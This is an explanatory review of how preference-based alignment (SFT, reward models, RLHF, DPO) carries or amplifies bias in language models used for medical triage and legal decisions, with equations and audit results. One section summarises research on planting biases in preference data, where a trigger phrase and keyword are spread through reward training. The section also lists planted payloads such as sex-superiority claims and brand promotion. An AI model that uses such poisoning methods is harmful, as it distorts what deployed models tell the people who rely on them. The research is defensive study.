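# Biases in preference-aligned language models used for decisions in healthcare, law and criminal justice

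## How preference-based alignment works and what counts as bias in a decision

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on comparisons of answers so that it learns to give the kind of answer that people, or an AI judge in their place, prefer. It is a standard late stage in building a chatbot. Models trained this way now give advice on triage and treatment, legal disputes, police work and sentencing, usually as decision support, meaning that the model recommends or drafts and a person formally decides. Bias in this setting means that the advice differs between groups of people without a good reason, and it takes some care to establish both the difference and the lack of a good reason.

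In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same description of two weeks of headache that painkillers did not relieve, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, followed by the patient's age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised going to the emergency room in 96.7% of 30 runs when the patient was a 25-year-old man, but in only 6.7% when the patient was a 25-year-old woman. The rate fell from 66.7% to 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 23.3% to zero for Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the three models showed this gap when the patient was 65.

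The models gave young women and young men nearly the same severity scores but different diagnoses. For young women they settled on idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that affects five to nine women for every man, mostly women of childbearing age, and that doctors usually manage in outpatient clinics. For young men, Claude and GPT more often listed a tumour or other mass as a possible cause, which is a reason to go to the emergency room. The models drew on a true statistic, but Wong argues that they used it badly, since the condition can destroy a patient's sight and the symptoms need urgent investigation whatever their cause. No clinician rated the cases, so the experiment cannot show whether the emergency room rate for women or for men is closer to correct. The models also had to choose one of three options (emergency room, appointment or self-care),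 and many of the appointments for women came with a note that the evaluation was urgent.

ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that advises people on how urgently to seek care, launched in January 2026, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The study behind that announcement, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reports that the tool has millions of users. Across 960 responses to 60 cases that clinicians wrote, the tool rated 52% of the true emergencies as less urgent than they were. Hospitals are also piloting language models for triage, according to *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026).

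### From text prediction to preferred answers

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, as Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*. Pre-training adjusts the model on a vast body of text until those predictions are good, which means making this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

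Here $\pi$ is the model and can be read as "the probability of", and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on the token that came next. Training on this loss produces the base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the Llama 3.1 405B base model, which completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name and then produces unrelated text about a gambling statute and plant breeders' rights.

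Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model what an answer looks like. People write or select good answers, and training raises their probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example answer, $D$ is the set of examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to train InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for the field (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

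The model then produces several answers to one prompt, and a labeller ranks them by preference. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and showed them between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that such data aligns a model to the preferences "of a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and the researchers themselves. In later systems, an AI judge often does part of the labelling.

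To turn these choices into a number, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* along with the formulas that follow:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r_2 - r_1)}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a score for an answer; $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for the rewards of the two answers; and $\exp$ is the exponential function. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer wins, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Nobody can observe the true reward, so developers train a reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, to predict the labellers' choices:

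$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

In each pair, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. $D$ is now the set of comparisons, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss has no term for whether an answer was true or whether the person it concerned was treated fairly, so truth and fairness affect it only as far as they influenced the labeller's choices.

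Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) now trains the language model to score well on the reward model without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\, y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and it generates the answers $y$ that the reward model scores. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over answers generated by $\pi_\theta$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability $\pi_\theta$ assigns to an answer and the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ assigns to it. The coefficient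 $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the model would move towards odd answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual training algorithm.

This problem has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,/\,Z(x)$$

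Here $\pi^*$ is the best possible model under the objective, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Dividing the expression for one answer by the expression for another removes $Z(x)$ and leaves the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

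Preference training removes a leaning inherited from the SFT model only where the reward favors the other answer. Suppose the SFT model is three times as likely to advise a young woman to book an appointment as to go to the emergency room, and the reward model scores the two answers equally. The aligned model keeps the three-to-one odds. A small difference in reward can also create a leaning. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about seven. Real training only approximates the optimum, so these figures show the direction of the effect, not its size in any actual product.

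Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut through the same mathematics. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards, to express the reward in terms of the model, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. The awkward constant $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs only the comparisons and two copies of the language model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log(\rho_w / \rho_l)\big)\big]$$

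Here $\rho_w$ is the probability the model in training gives the winning answer, divided by the probability the reference model gives it, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the losing answer. The other symbols are defined as before. Each training step makes the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely, with the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. This method has no separate reward model to inspect, but it learns from the same labels, including any prejudice in them.

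Most finished models go through more than preference training. Lambert lists three methods currently used after pre-training: preference training, SFT, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that can be checked, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. An aligned model, meaning one that has been through SFT and preference training, may therefore have acquired a given tendency at any of several stages.

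### Stereotypes, allocations and fairness

Writers on bias distinguish harms of representation from harms of allocation, and *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adopts this division. A stereotype is a harm of representation because it depicts a group in an overgeneralised or demeaning way, such as when a model assumes that a doctor is a man and a nurse is a woman. Harms of allocation occur when things such as scans, places in the queue or shorter sentences are distributed unequally. Either harm can occur without the other. Wong's triage answers, for example, do not insult women, but they still leave the young woman waiting for an appointment.

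The direct way to look for unequal allocation is the paired test: give a model the same case twice with only the group marker changed, and compare the answers. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, write the standard behind it as

$$f(x_{\text{clin}}, d_i) = f(x_{\text{clin}}, d_j)$$

where $f$ is the model's triage decision, $x_{\text{clin}}$ the clinical facts, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ any two demographic profiles. Matched individuals should get the same answer. A different standard compares averages across groups. Young and Matthews measure it as the demographic parity difference,

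$$\text{DPD} = \left|P(\text{ESI}\le 2\mid \text{female}) - P(\text{ESI}\le 2\mid \text{male})\right|$$

in which ESI is the Emergency Severity Index, the five-level American triage scale on which 1 is the most urgent, and $P$ is the share of each sex that the model places in the top two levels.

A model can meet the second standard and fail the first. Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs from the records of a Boston emergency department, swapping the patient's sex and first name. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a parity difference of 0.024, below the limit of 0.05 that they had set in advance. But when its answer changed within a pair, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. These changes occurred in 12% of pairs and had little effect on the averages.

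The rate at which models changed their answers in the same audit looks more dramatic but deserves less weight. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer in 43.8% of pairs, though its parity difference was only 0.007. It changed its answer in 63.5% of pairs after Young and Matthews removed name, age and sex, which should have made the two versions of each case identical. Most of its changes therefore look like instability. DeepSeek's rate barely fell (11.9%) when the same details were removed, but its tilt against women vanished, so the tilt is better evidence of bias.

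Calibration, a further standard, requires a given triage level to mean the same thing for both sexes. For example, the hospital should go on to admit equal shares of the women and men at that level. DeepSeek passed this test as well. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold, except in degenerate cases. Such differences also create a tension with equal averages. Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones need admission. A rule that flags the same share of each group has to miss older patients who need admission or flag younger ones who don't. Choosing among the standards is a value judgement, and a developer who reports only one has made that judgement without disclosing it.

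The example also shows why a difference may be right. A disparity is any gap in recommendations between groups, justified or not. Some medical disparities are clearly justified, so Young and Matthews left obstetric cases out of their sample and did not swap the sex of patients with prostate or ovarian complaints. Others are open to argument. Lee and colleagues concede that sex can be a legitimate factor in triage, but they adopt equal treatment as a working assumption because the current ESI guidelines contain no explicit rules by sex or race. The law also makes legitimate distinctions. Courts generally apply different rules when sentencing a 15-year-old than when sentencing an adult who did the same thing, and disability can create a duty to treat someone differently. A paired test can establish that the group marker changed the answer, but deciding whether it should have requires medical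 or legal judgment.

### How these models differ from older risk scores

Hospitals and courts relied on statistical scores long before language models. The best known in criminal justice is COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending. The developer of such a score picks an outcome from past records, such as hospital admission or a new arrest, and fits a function that predicts it from a fixed list of inputs. Bias often enters through the choice of outcome. In a case that Young and Matthews recount, a health score that affected millions of patients used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, and so underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The fault was serious, but critics could identify the chosen outcome, show what was wrong with it and propose another.

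Preference training rewards a model for answers that labellers liked, mostly on subjects other than triage or sentencing. In InstructGPT's comparison data, 45.6% of prompts were for generating text and 3.5% were for classification, the nearest task to assigning a triage level. When the model ranks a patient's urgency, it is generalising from other tasks. The preference loss includes no recorded outcomes for triage or sentencing against which to check the model's answers.

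A classifier trained on past human decisions is not necessarily fairer than a preference-aligned model. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Boston emergency records. A classifier built on BioBERT, an earlier biomedical language model, and trained on the triage levels nurses had recorded matched the nurse's level in 67.9% of test cases. GPT-4o matched it in 56.8% of cases with a plain prompt and 67.8% when the prompt included 40 similar past cases. But the nurse's level is a first judgement made under pressure, and it reflects any errors or prejudices behind that judgement. A hospital that gives a language model past cases therefore passes on any such errors and prejudices, in addition to any bias from preference training.

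### Two kinds of evidence

Measuring how alignment affects bias requires testing the same model before and after alignment. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested three Pythia models and Llama-7B, none larger than 7 billion parameters. It tested each as a base model, after SFT, and after PPO and DPO, which both started from the same SFT model. In one test, the models were asked whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements. Their rate of agreement rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8, but most of the rise came at the SFT stage, so comparing only the first and last versions would have overstated the effect of preference training.

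Even this design can mislead, because base models are poor at answering questions and part of any change may come from a model learning to reply at all. A good comparison therefore needs a prompt that both versions can handle. It also needs access to the earlier versions, which many developers do not release. *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe models whose developers released the checkpoints from every major stage of training, which makes such comparisons easier.

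Most of the evidence from hospitals and courts comes from running paired tests on a finished model and reporting a disparity. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 205 emergency patients, varying each patient's sex and race across 12 combinations. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average urgency score of 2.38 and white men 3.05, where a lower score means the patient should be seen sooner. This runs against the usual pattern of disadvantage in healthcare, and Lee and colleagues suggest that safety-oriented reinforcement learning may have caused it. Wong found a disparity that follows a familiar pattern and attributes it to the medical text the models learned from. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study can confirm its own because neither tested a base model.

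The source of a bias matters a good deal to anyone trying to repair the model. If the bias came from pre-training and the reward neither favors nor penalizes it, removing prejudiced labels from the preference data will leave it in place. The source hardly matters to a hospital about to buy a system, which needs to know how the finished product treats its patients.

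## How biased preferences enter the reward

A preference label records which of two answers somebody chose, but not what group they belong to, what they know about the subject or why they chose it. A prejudice that many labellers share therefore looks the same in the data as good judgement.

### Who labels the answers

*Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes several sources of preference labels: paid contractors, ChatGPT users who saw two answers side by side, visitors to the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and people who pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Where software can check an answer, developers can also build preference pairs automatically, for example by ranking a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one. A typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is wasted while the two sides settle on a method.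 Outsiders usually don't see labellers' instructions, and few developers of open models release human preference data and explain how they collected it. Outsiders therefore usually cannot find out who judged a commercial model's answers about medicine or law, or whether any of those people were qualified.

A labeller's expertise matters on such subjects. In Wong's triage experiment, for example, a young woman has headaches and blurred vision. A contractor without medical training can judge which of two replies is clearer or kinder, but may not notice that one of them treats an urgent problem as routine. If a neurologist labels the same pair, the standard loss gives the neurologist's choice no extra weight. The loss also ignores how strongly each labeller felt, so a slight preference for the tone of one reply counts as much as a choice made because the other contains a dangerous error. Anthropic's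 early labelling scale had eight points and no option for a tie, while Chatbot Arena lets people declare one, but according to Lambert almost every developer reduces such judgements to a winner and a loser before training.

Since labels omit the reason for a choice, a reward model can also learn to score the wrong feature. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a standard ranking, on questions of general knowledge and mathematics. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Honest medical and legal opinions often contain hedges, so a reward that penalizes hedging is a poor way to train an adviser. An older reward model favored wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the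 data to remove that bias, gave correct answers lower scores for being long. The study did not trace these biases to particular labels, but it shows how far a reward can drift from correctness.

### How pooling turns disagreement into one score

Labellers often disagree, and the usual method fits one reward model to all of them. Suppose that 70% of labellers prefer answer X to answer Y with probability 0.8, and that the other 30% prefer X with probability only 0.1. The pooled preference for X is

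$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$$

and the Bradley-Terry model turns it into a reward gap of

$$r_X - r_Y = \ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.364$$

Fitting each group separately would give a gap of 1.39 in favor of X for the larger group and 2.20 in favor of Y for the smaller group. The pooled gap fits neither group, but would fit a population in which everyone mildly prefers X.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. At the optimum, it multiplies the starting odds of X over Y by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With even starting odds and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 38, so the model gives X about 97% of the time and Y about 3%, even though 41% of the preferences were for Y.

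The starting odds matter as well, as these results for the same reward gap show:

| Share of X before training | Share of X after, $\beta = 1$ | Share of X after, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.3% | above 99.9% |
| 50% | 59% | 97% |
| 25% | 32% | 93% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 28% |

Only one of these cases, with even starting odds and $\beta = 1$, reproduces the labellers' 59%. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the model almost entirely ignores a minority preference. They attribute this to a reference model that already favors one answer, as in the top and bottom rows of the table, and it occurs even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. A small $\beta$ is a separate cause, and it favors whichever answer has the higher reward. With no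 penalty, the model would always give the answer preferred by a 51% majority.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for lopsided odds in real models by having Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B write two answers to each prompt. The reference model very often gave one answer nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's odds were much more even. However, the probability of a text falls with its length, so two answers of different lengths tend to have extreme odds whatever they recommend. A triage recommendation can also be worded in thousands of ways, so lopsided odds between two particular texts need not mean lopsided odds between recommending the emergency room and recommending an appointment.

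Their remedy is to replace the penalty. They asked what function $R$ of an answer's probability $\pi$ would make the trained model reproduce the reward model's own preferences. If there are $k$ possible answers, training maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i\,\big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big)$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum, $r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every answer. Matching requires $\pi_i$ to be proportional to $\exp(r_i)$, so that $r_i$ equals $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Putting this into the condition gives a differential equation whose solution, apart from terms that do not affect the result, is

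$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi$$

This is the matching regularizer. Its average over answers is the entropy of the model's output, so it rewards variety. In the worked example, it gives X a share of $e^{0.364}/(1+e^{0.364})$, or 59%, regardless of the starting odds.

The plain version failed in practice because it also encouraged nonsense, and OPT-1.3B stopped writing natural sentences. Xiao and colleagues then restricted the new term to text to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. The restricted version reduced the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where zero is a perfect match. The Llama model's answers also became more than twice as long. Its text became somewhat less predictable, which usually indicates lower quality.

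Matching suits questions of taste, and Xiao and colleagues limit it to prompts with no single correct answer. If 41% of labellers wrongly think that a symptom can wait, a hospital does not want a model that advises waiting 41% of the time. The method would also reproduce a prejudice in the same proportion as it appears in the labels. It does not give the minority what they want either, since everyone who asks has the same 59% chance of getting X.

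Pooling also ignores how strongly labellers hold their preferences. If the shares in the example were 60% and 40%, the pooled preference for X would be 0.52, so X would still have the higher reward. But if each group's separate reward gap measures how much it cares, the average over all labellers would slightly favor Y. Theorists measure this loss as distortion, the ratio of the best average satisfaction a model could achieve to the average satisfaction RLHF delivers. Gölz and colleagues showed in 2025 that distortion can grow exponentially when labellers' preferences differ. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* argues in response that, when developers cap the rewards, the exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the reference model tends to give. If that is right, developers can limit the distortion by collecting comparisons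 on the reference model's own answers. Both results concern average satisfaction, which can be high even when a small group gets bad results.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

Another proposal is to stop pooling raters' preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference) simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. One third of the raters preferred short answers, one third detailed ones and one third technical, formal ones, and each group chose according to its preference 80% to 85% of the time. The paper's method, Preference-Aware RLHF (PA-RLHF), sorts the comparisons into three clusters without being given the raters' true groups and fits a reward model to each cluster.

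A single pooled reward model agreed with the raters' choices in 46.9% of test cases, while separate models for the three groups agreed in 67.9%. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Agreement rose for all three groups, but the group with the highest agreement under the pooled model (56.2%) had the lowest under the separate models (63.5%).

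These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The pooled model was a very weak baseline, since a coin toss would be right about half the time. Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each had 20 raters, so the experiment did not test whether a large group's preferences override a small one's. The raters were programs that disagreed only about length and style, and they did not represent demographic groups or differences in expertise. The reward models were simple logistic regressions, and nobody trained a language model using them, so the experiment did not measure any effect on a finished model's answers.

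Style is also an easy case for using a separate reward for each group of labellers, because giving short answers to people who like them does no harm. In triage or sentencing, however, two people with the same relevant facts should normally get the same recommendation, and separate rewards could preserve one group's prejudice against another just as they preserve a preference for short answers.

### What audits of reward models have found

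A reward model is easier to examine than a chatbot in one respect, because it cannot refuse to answer or go off topic. An auditor gives it a prompt with several possible answers and compares the scores. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) did this with seven open reward models and four datasets, one of which drew on American opinion surveys and covered 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. Yang converted the scores for each question into a distribution over the answers and measured how close it was to each group's real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

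The choice of reward model made the largest difference. On a second, international dataset, closeness to all respondents taken together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the order of the groups tended to be similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the American surveys. The models' scores were closest to the views of people from the American South with less formal education. Adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's views.

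The ranking of groups is better evidence than the absolute figures because reward models use different scales. A model that gives all answers similar scores will produce a flat distribution, which may resemble a divided public without representing anybody's opinions. Yang gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may rank the groups differently.

The seven models had less in common on stereotypes. In one test item, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. Without further facts, the right answer is "unknown". The reward model Beaver never gave its highest score to an "unknown" answer anywhere in the test, while Pythia-1B strongly favored such answers. Both tendencies are unsafe in police work. A model that always favors "unknown" does well on the ambiguous items but fails the versions in which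 one of the men has confessed.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), first released as *Misaligned by Reward: Socially Undesirable Preferences in LLMs*, reports a broader audit of 27 models. The audit used 2,123 pairs of sentences, one fitting a stereotype and one contradicting it. Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, favored the sentence against the stereotype in 49% of pairs overall. The figure was 36% for gender, 42% for profession, 57% for race and 60% for religion, so the overall score was near even only because opposite leanings cancelled out. Of the 16 audited models built purely as reward models, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and none leaned the other way.

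A single bias score for a reward model is weak evidence of how it will behave in use, because the result can change with the test and the wording of the task. ArmoRM-8B was almost exactly neutral when Ghazaryan and Dönmez swapped "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations, but it favored the sentence against the gender stereotype in only 33% of the other pairs, the lowest figure of the five models they studied in depth. InternLM2-7B favored sentences against stereotypes in 59% of pairs, but in only 45% after the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text.

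Some of these leanings may come from the underlying language model rather than the labels. Developers often build a reward model by adding a scoring layer to an existing language model, so the reward model starts with whatever that model learned from its training text. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the family of the underlying language model was a better predictor of whether a reward model avoided racial and religious stereotypes than the reward model's rank on a standard benchmark. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes an audit that scored every token in the vocabularies of ten leading reward models as a reply to a value-laden prompt. It found marked differences even between models with similar training. Developers who clean up the labels should therefore still test the reward model. None of these audits involved training a language model on the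 rewards, so they do not show how much of the bias reaches the finished model.

### Why equal average reward is a poor standard

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, measured fairness between groups who ask different questions. Their groups were eight academic disciplines, and they collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a given title, and the answer was the abstract that experts had written. If the abstracts were equally good, as the researchers assumed, a fair reward model should give each discipline the same average score.

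All eight reward models failed this test. In every model, the differences between disciplines were statistically significant overall and in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines. The largest difference in each model ranged from 9.78% to 262.89% of that model's mean reward. The two models that ranked highest on a standard benchmark had the smallest percentages, and Song and colleagues concluded that better reward models are also fairer.

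The standard itself has a basic flaw. Preference training only ever compares answers to the same prompt. As Rafailov and colleagues proved, it is possible to add any amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt,

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

without changing either the predicted preferences or the optimal language model. Suppose two answers to an economist's question score 5 and 4, and two answers to a physicist's question score 2 and 1. The averages are 4.5 and 1.5, which looks very unfair to the physicist. Subtracting 3 from both of the economist's scores makes the averages equal, but each pair still has a gap of 1, and the optimal model stays exactly the same. Equal averages are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for equal treatment by the trained model.

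The percentages have a similar problem, since adding a constant to all of a model's scores changes their mean and therefore the model's percentage. Nemotron-4-340B had the second-smallest percentage but the second-strongest statistical evidence of differences between disciplines. Academic disciplines are also a weak proxy for race, sex or age. The standard would matter if a developer applied one cut-off score to answers from many prompts, for instance to select training data, because the level of the scores would determine whose questions were kept.

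A sounder test for triage or sentencing compares reward gaps. Let $x_f$ and $x_m$ be the same case with a female and a male patient, $y_1$ the advice to go to the emergency room and $y_2$ the advice to book an appointment. The quantity to examine is

$$\Delta = \big[r(x_f,y_1) - r(x_f,y_2)\big] - \big[r(x_m,y_1) - r(x_m,y_2)\big]$$

Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels out. If $\Delta$ is zero, the reward favors the emergency room equally for both patients. If $\Delta$ is negative, the reward favors it more strongly for the man than for the woman, and whether that is wrong is again a medical question. None of the audits above applied such a test to clinical or legal cases.

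### When better answers also carry a bias

Bias can enter the reward even if no labeller wants it. Suppose every good answer in the data has some irrelevant feature and no poor answer has it. A reward that gives 2 points for the feature alone fits the labels exactly as well as one that gives 2 points for quality alone. More labels of the same kind will not show which reward is correct.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that a reward model can learn a bias that is absent from the judge whose rankings it was trained on. They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it produced either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the higher-ranked answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the resulting pairs, and only the lower-ranked one did in 0.12%.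 With human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. When two answers had nearly the same content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs.

Training amplified both the quality and the keyword. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100% under both PPO and DPO. Without further training, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the share from 20% to 60%. The same selection method amplified nine more worrying biases, including claims that one sex is superior, populist propaganda and promotion of particular brands.

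The effect arose because the biased answers were also better. When they were only slightly better, selecting from 16 answers still raised the keyword's share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were no better, the share did not rise. Hahm and colleagues also mixed the tainted pairs into ordinary preference data and found that 5% was enough to produce amplification. Clean reward models did not solve the problem. Four independent models scored answers without the keyword higher, other things being equal, but still selected more answers with it because those answers were better.

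Alignment tampering doesn't require intent on the model's part, although the name suggests it. In a hypothetical medical case, if a model's most thorough triage answers also rely on statistics about the patient's sex, labellers who reward thoroughness will reinforce that reliance too. However, Hahm and colleagues deliberately planted the biases they studied, and they consider it an open question whether the effect arises in ordinary training.

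Existing defences limited the bias but also reduced the improvement in the model. Two reward-modelling methods designed to resist misleading features held the keyword's share to 59% and 67%, but the resulting models beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for a method that let the keyword take over completely. Developers can instead write a fairness constraint into the reward, if they know which bias to look for, or collect pairs in which the better answer lacks the bias, so that the labels separate quality from bias.

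## What each training stage does to stereotypes

Six studies tested models at successive stages of training, and their findings differ on whether alignment adds stereotypes, removes them or leaves them unchanged, largely because they measured different things. The associations between groups and traits that a model learns in pre-training hardly change later, but its answers and choices can change a good deal. Most of that change tends to come during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference training.

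### Agreement with stereotyped statements

The largest increase was in Li and colleagues' small models, which agreed with stereotyped statements more than twice as often after alignment. Each statement paired one of 24 demographic groups with one of 16 topics, and each pairing was worded three ways. Li and colleagues trained the models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which each conversation has a preferred and a rejected reply. SFT used only the preferred replies, and PPO and DPO then used the comparisons between preferred and rejected replies.

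The bias score in this test is the share of statements to which a model answers "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" gets the worst possible score, whatever it has learned about the groups. Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Statements that contradicted a stereotype could have shown whether the models had come to favor stereotypes or just to answer "yes" more often, but the test included none.

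An apparent improvement in the same study may have the same cause. The researchers described 983 morally wrong acts and asked the models whether each was against human morality. The share that the models missed fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO. Because "yes" was always the right answer, a model that had only become more likely to say yes would do better on this test and worse on the stereotype test. The models date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

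### Associations learned before alignment

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences avoids this problem, because the model doesn't have to answer anything. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used this method on more than 780 checkpoints. One of their tests has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable for its length:

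$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\log P(s_i)}{b(s_i)} > \frac{\log P(a_i)}{b(a_i)}\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the stereotyped sentence in pair $i$, $a_i$ is the contrary one, $P$ is the probability the model assigns to a sentence, $b$ is the sentence's length in bytes, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

For OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the score rose from 0.461 before training to 0.581 about 7% of the way through pre-training. It was 0.597 at the end of pre-training, 0.591 after SFT, 0.599 after DPO and 0.597 in the finished model. The change at the DPO stage was a net 14 pairs out of 1,677, or 0.8 percentage points. Scores varied more than that across ten versions of another small model that differed only in their random seed (a range of 3.9 points) and across 25 models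 trained on different collections of text (7.8 points).

The associations probably form so early because they are part of the ordinary word patterns that a model has to learn. Yahia and colleagues measured those patterns in a sample of the training text with pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

In this formula, $u$ is the word for the group, $v$ is the word for the trait, and $P$ is how often a word occurs in the text, or how often the two words occur close together. A positive value means the two words appear together more often than by chance. The models tended to favor the stereotype in the pairs where the training text linked the group more strongly with the stereotyped trait. This correlation was statistically significant from step 2,000 onwards, and later training largely preserved it.

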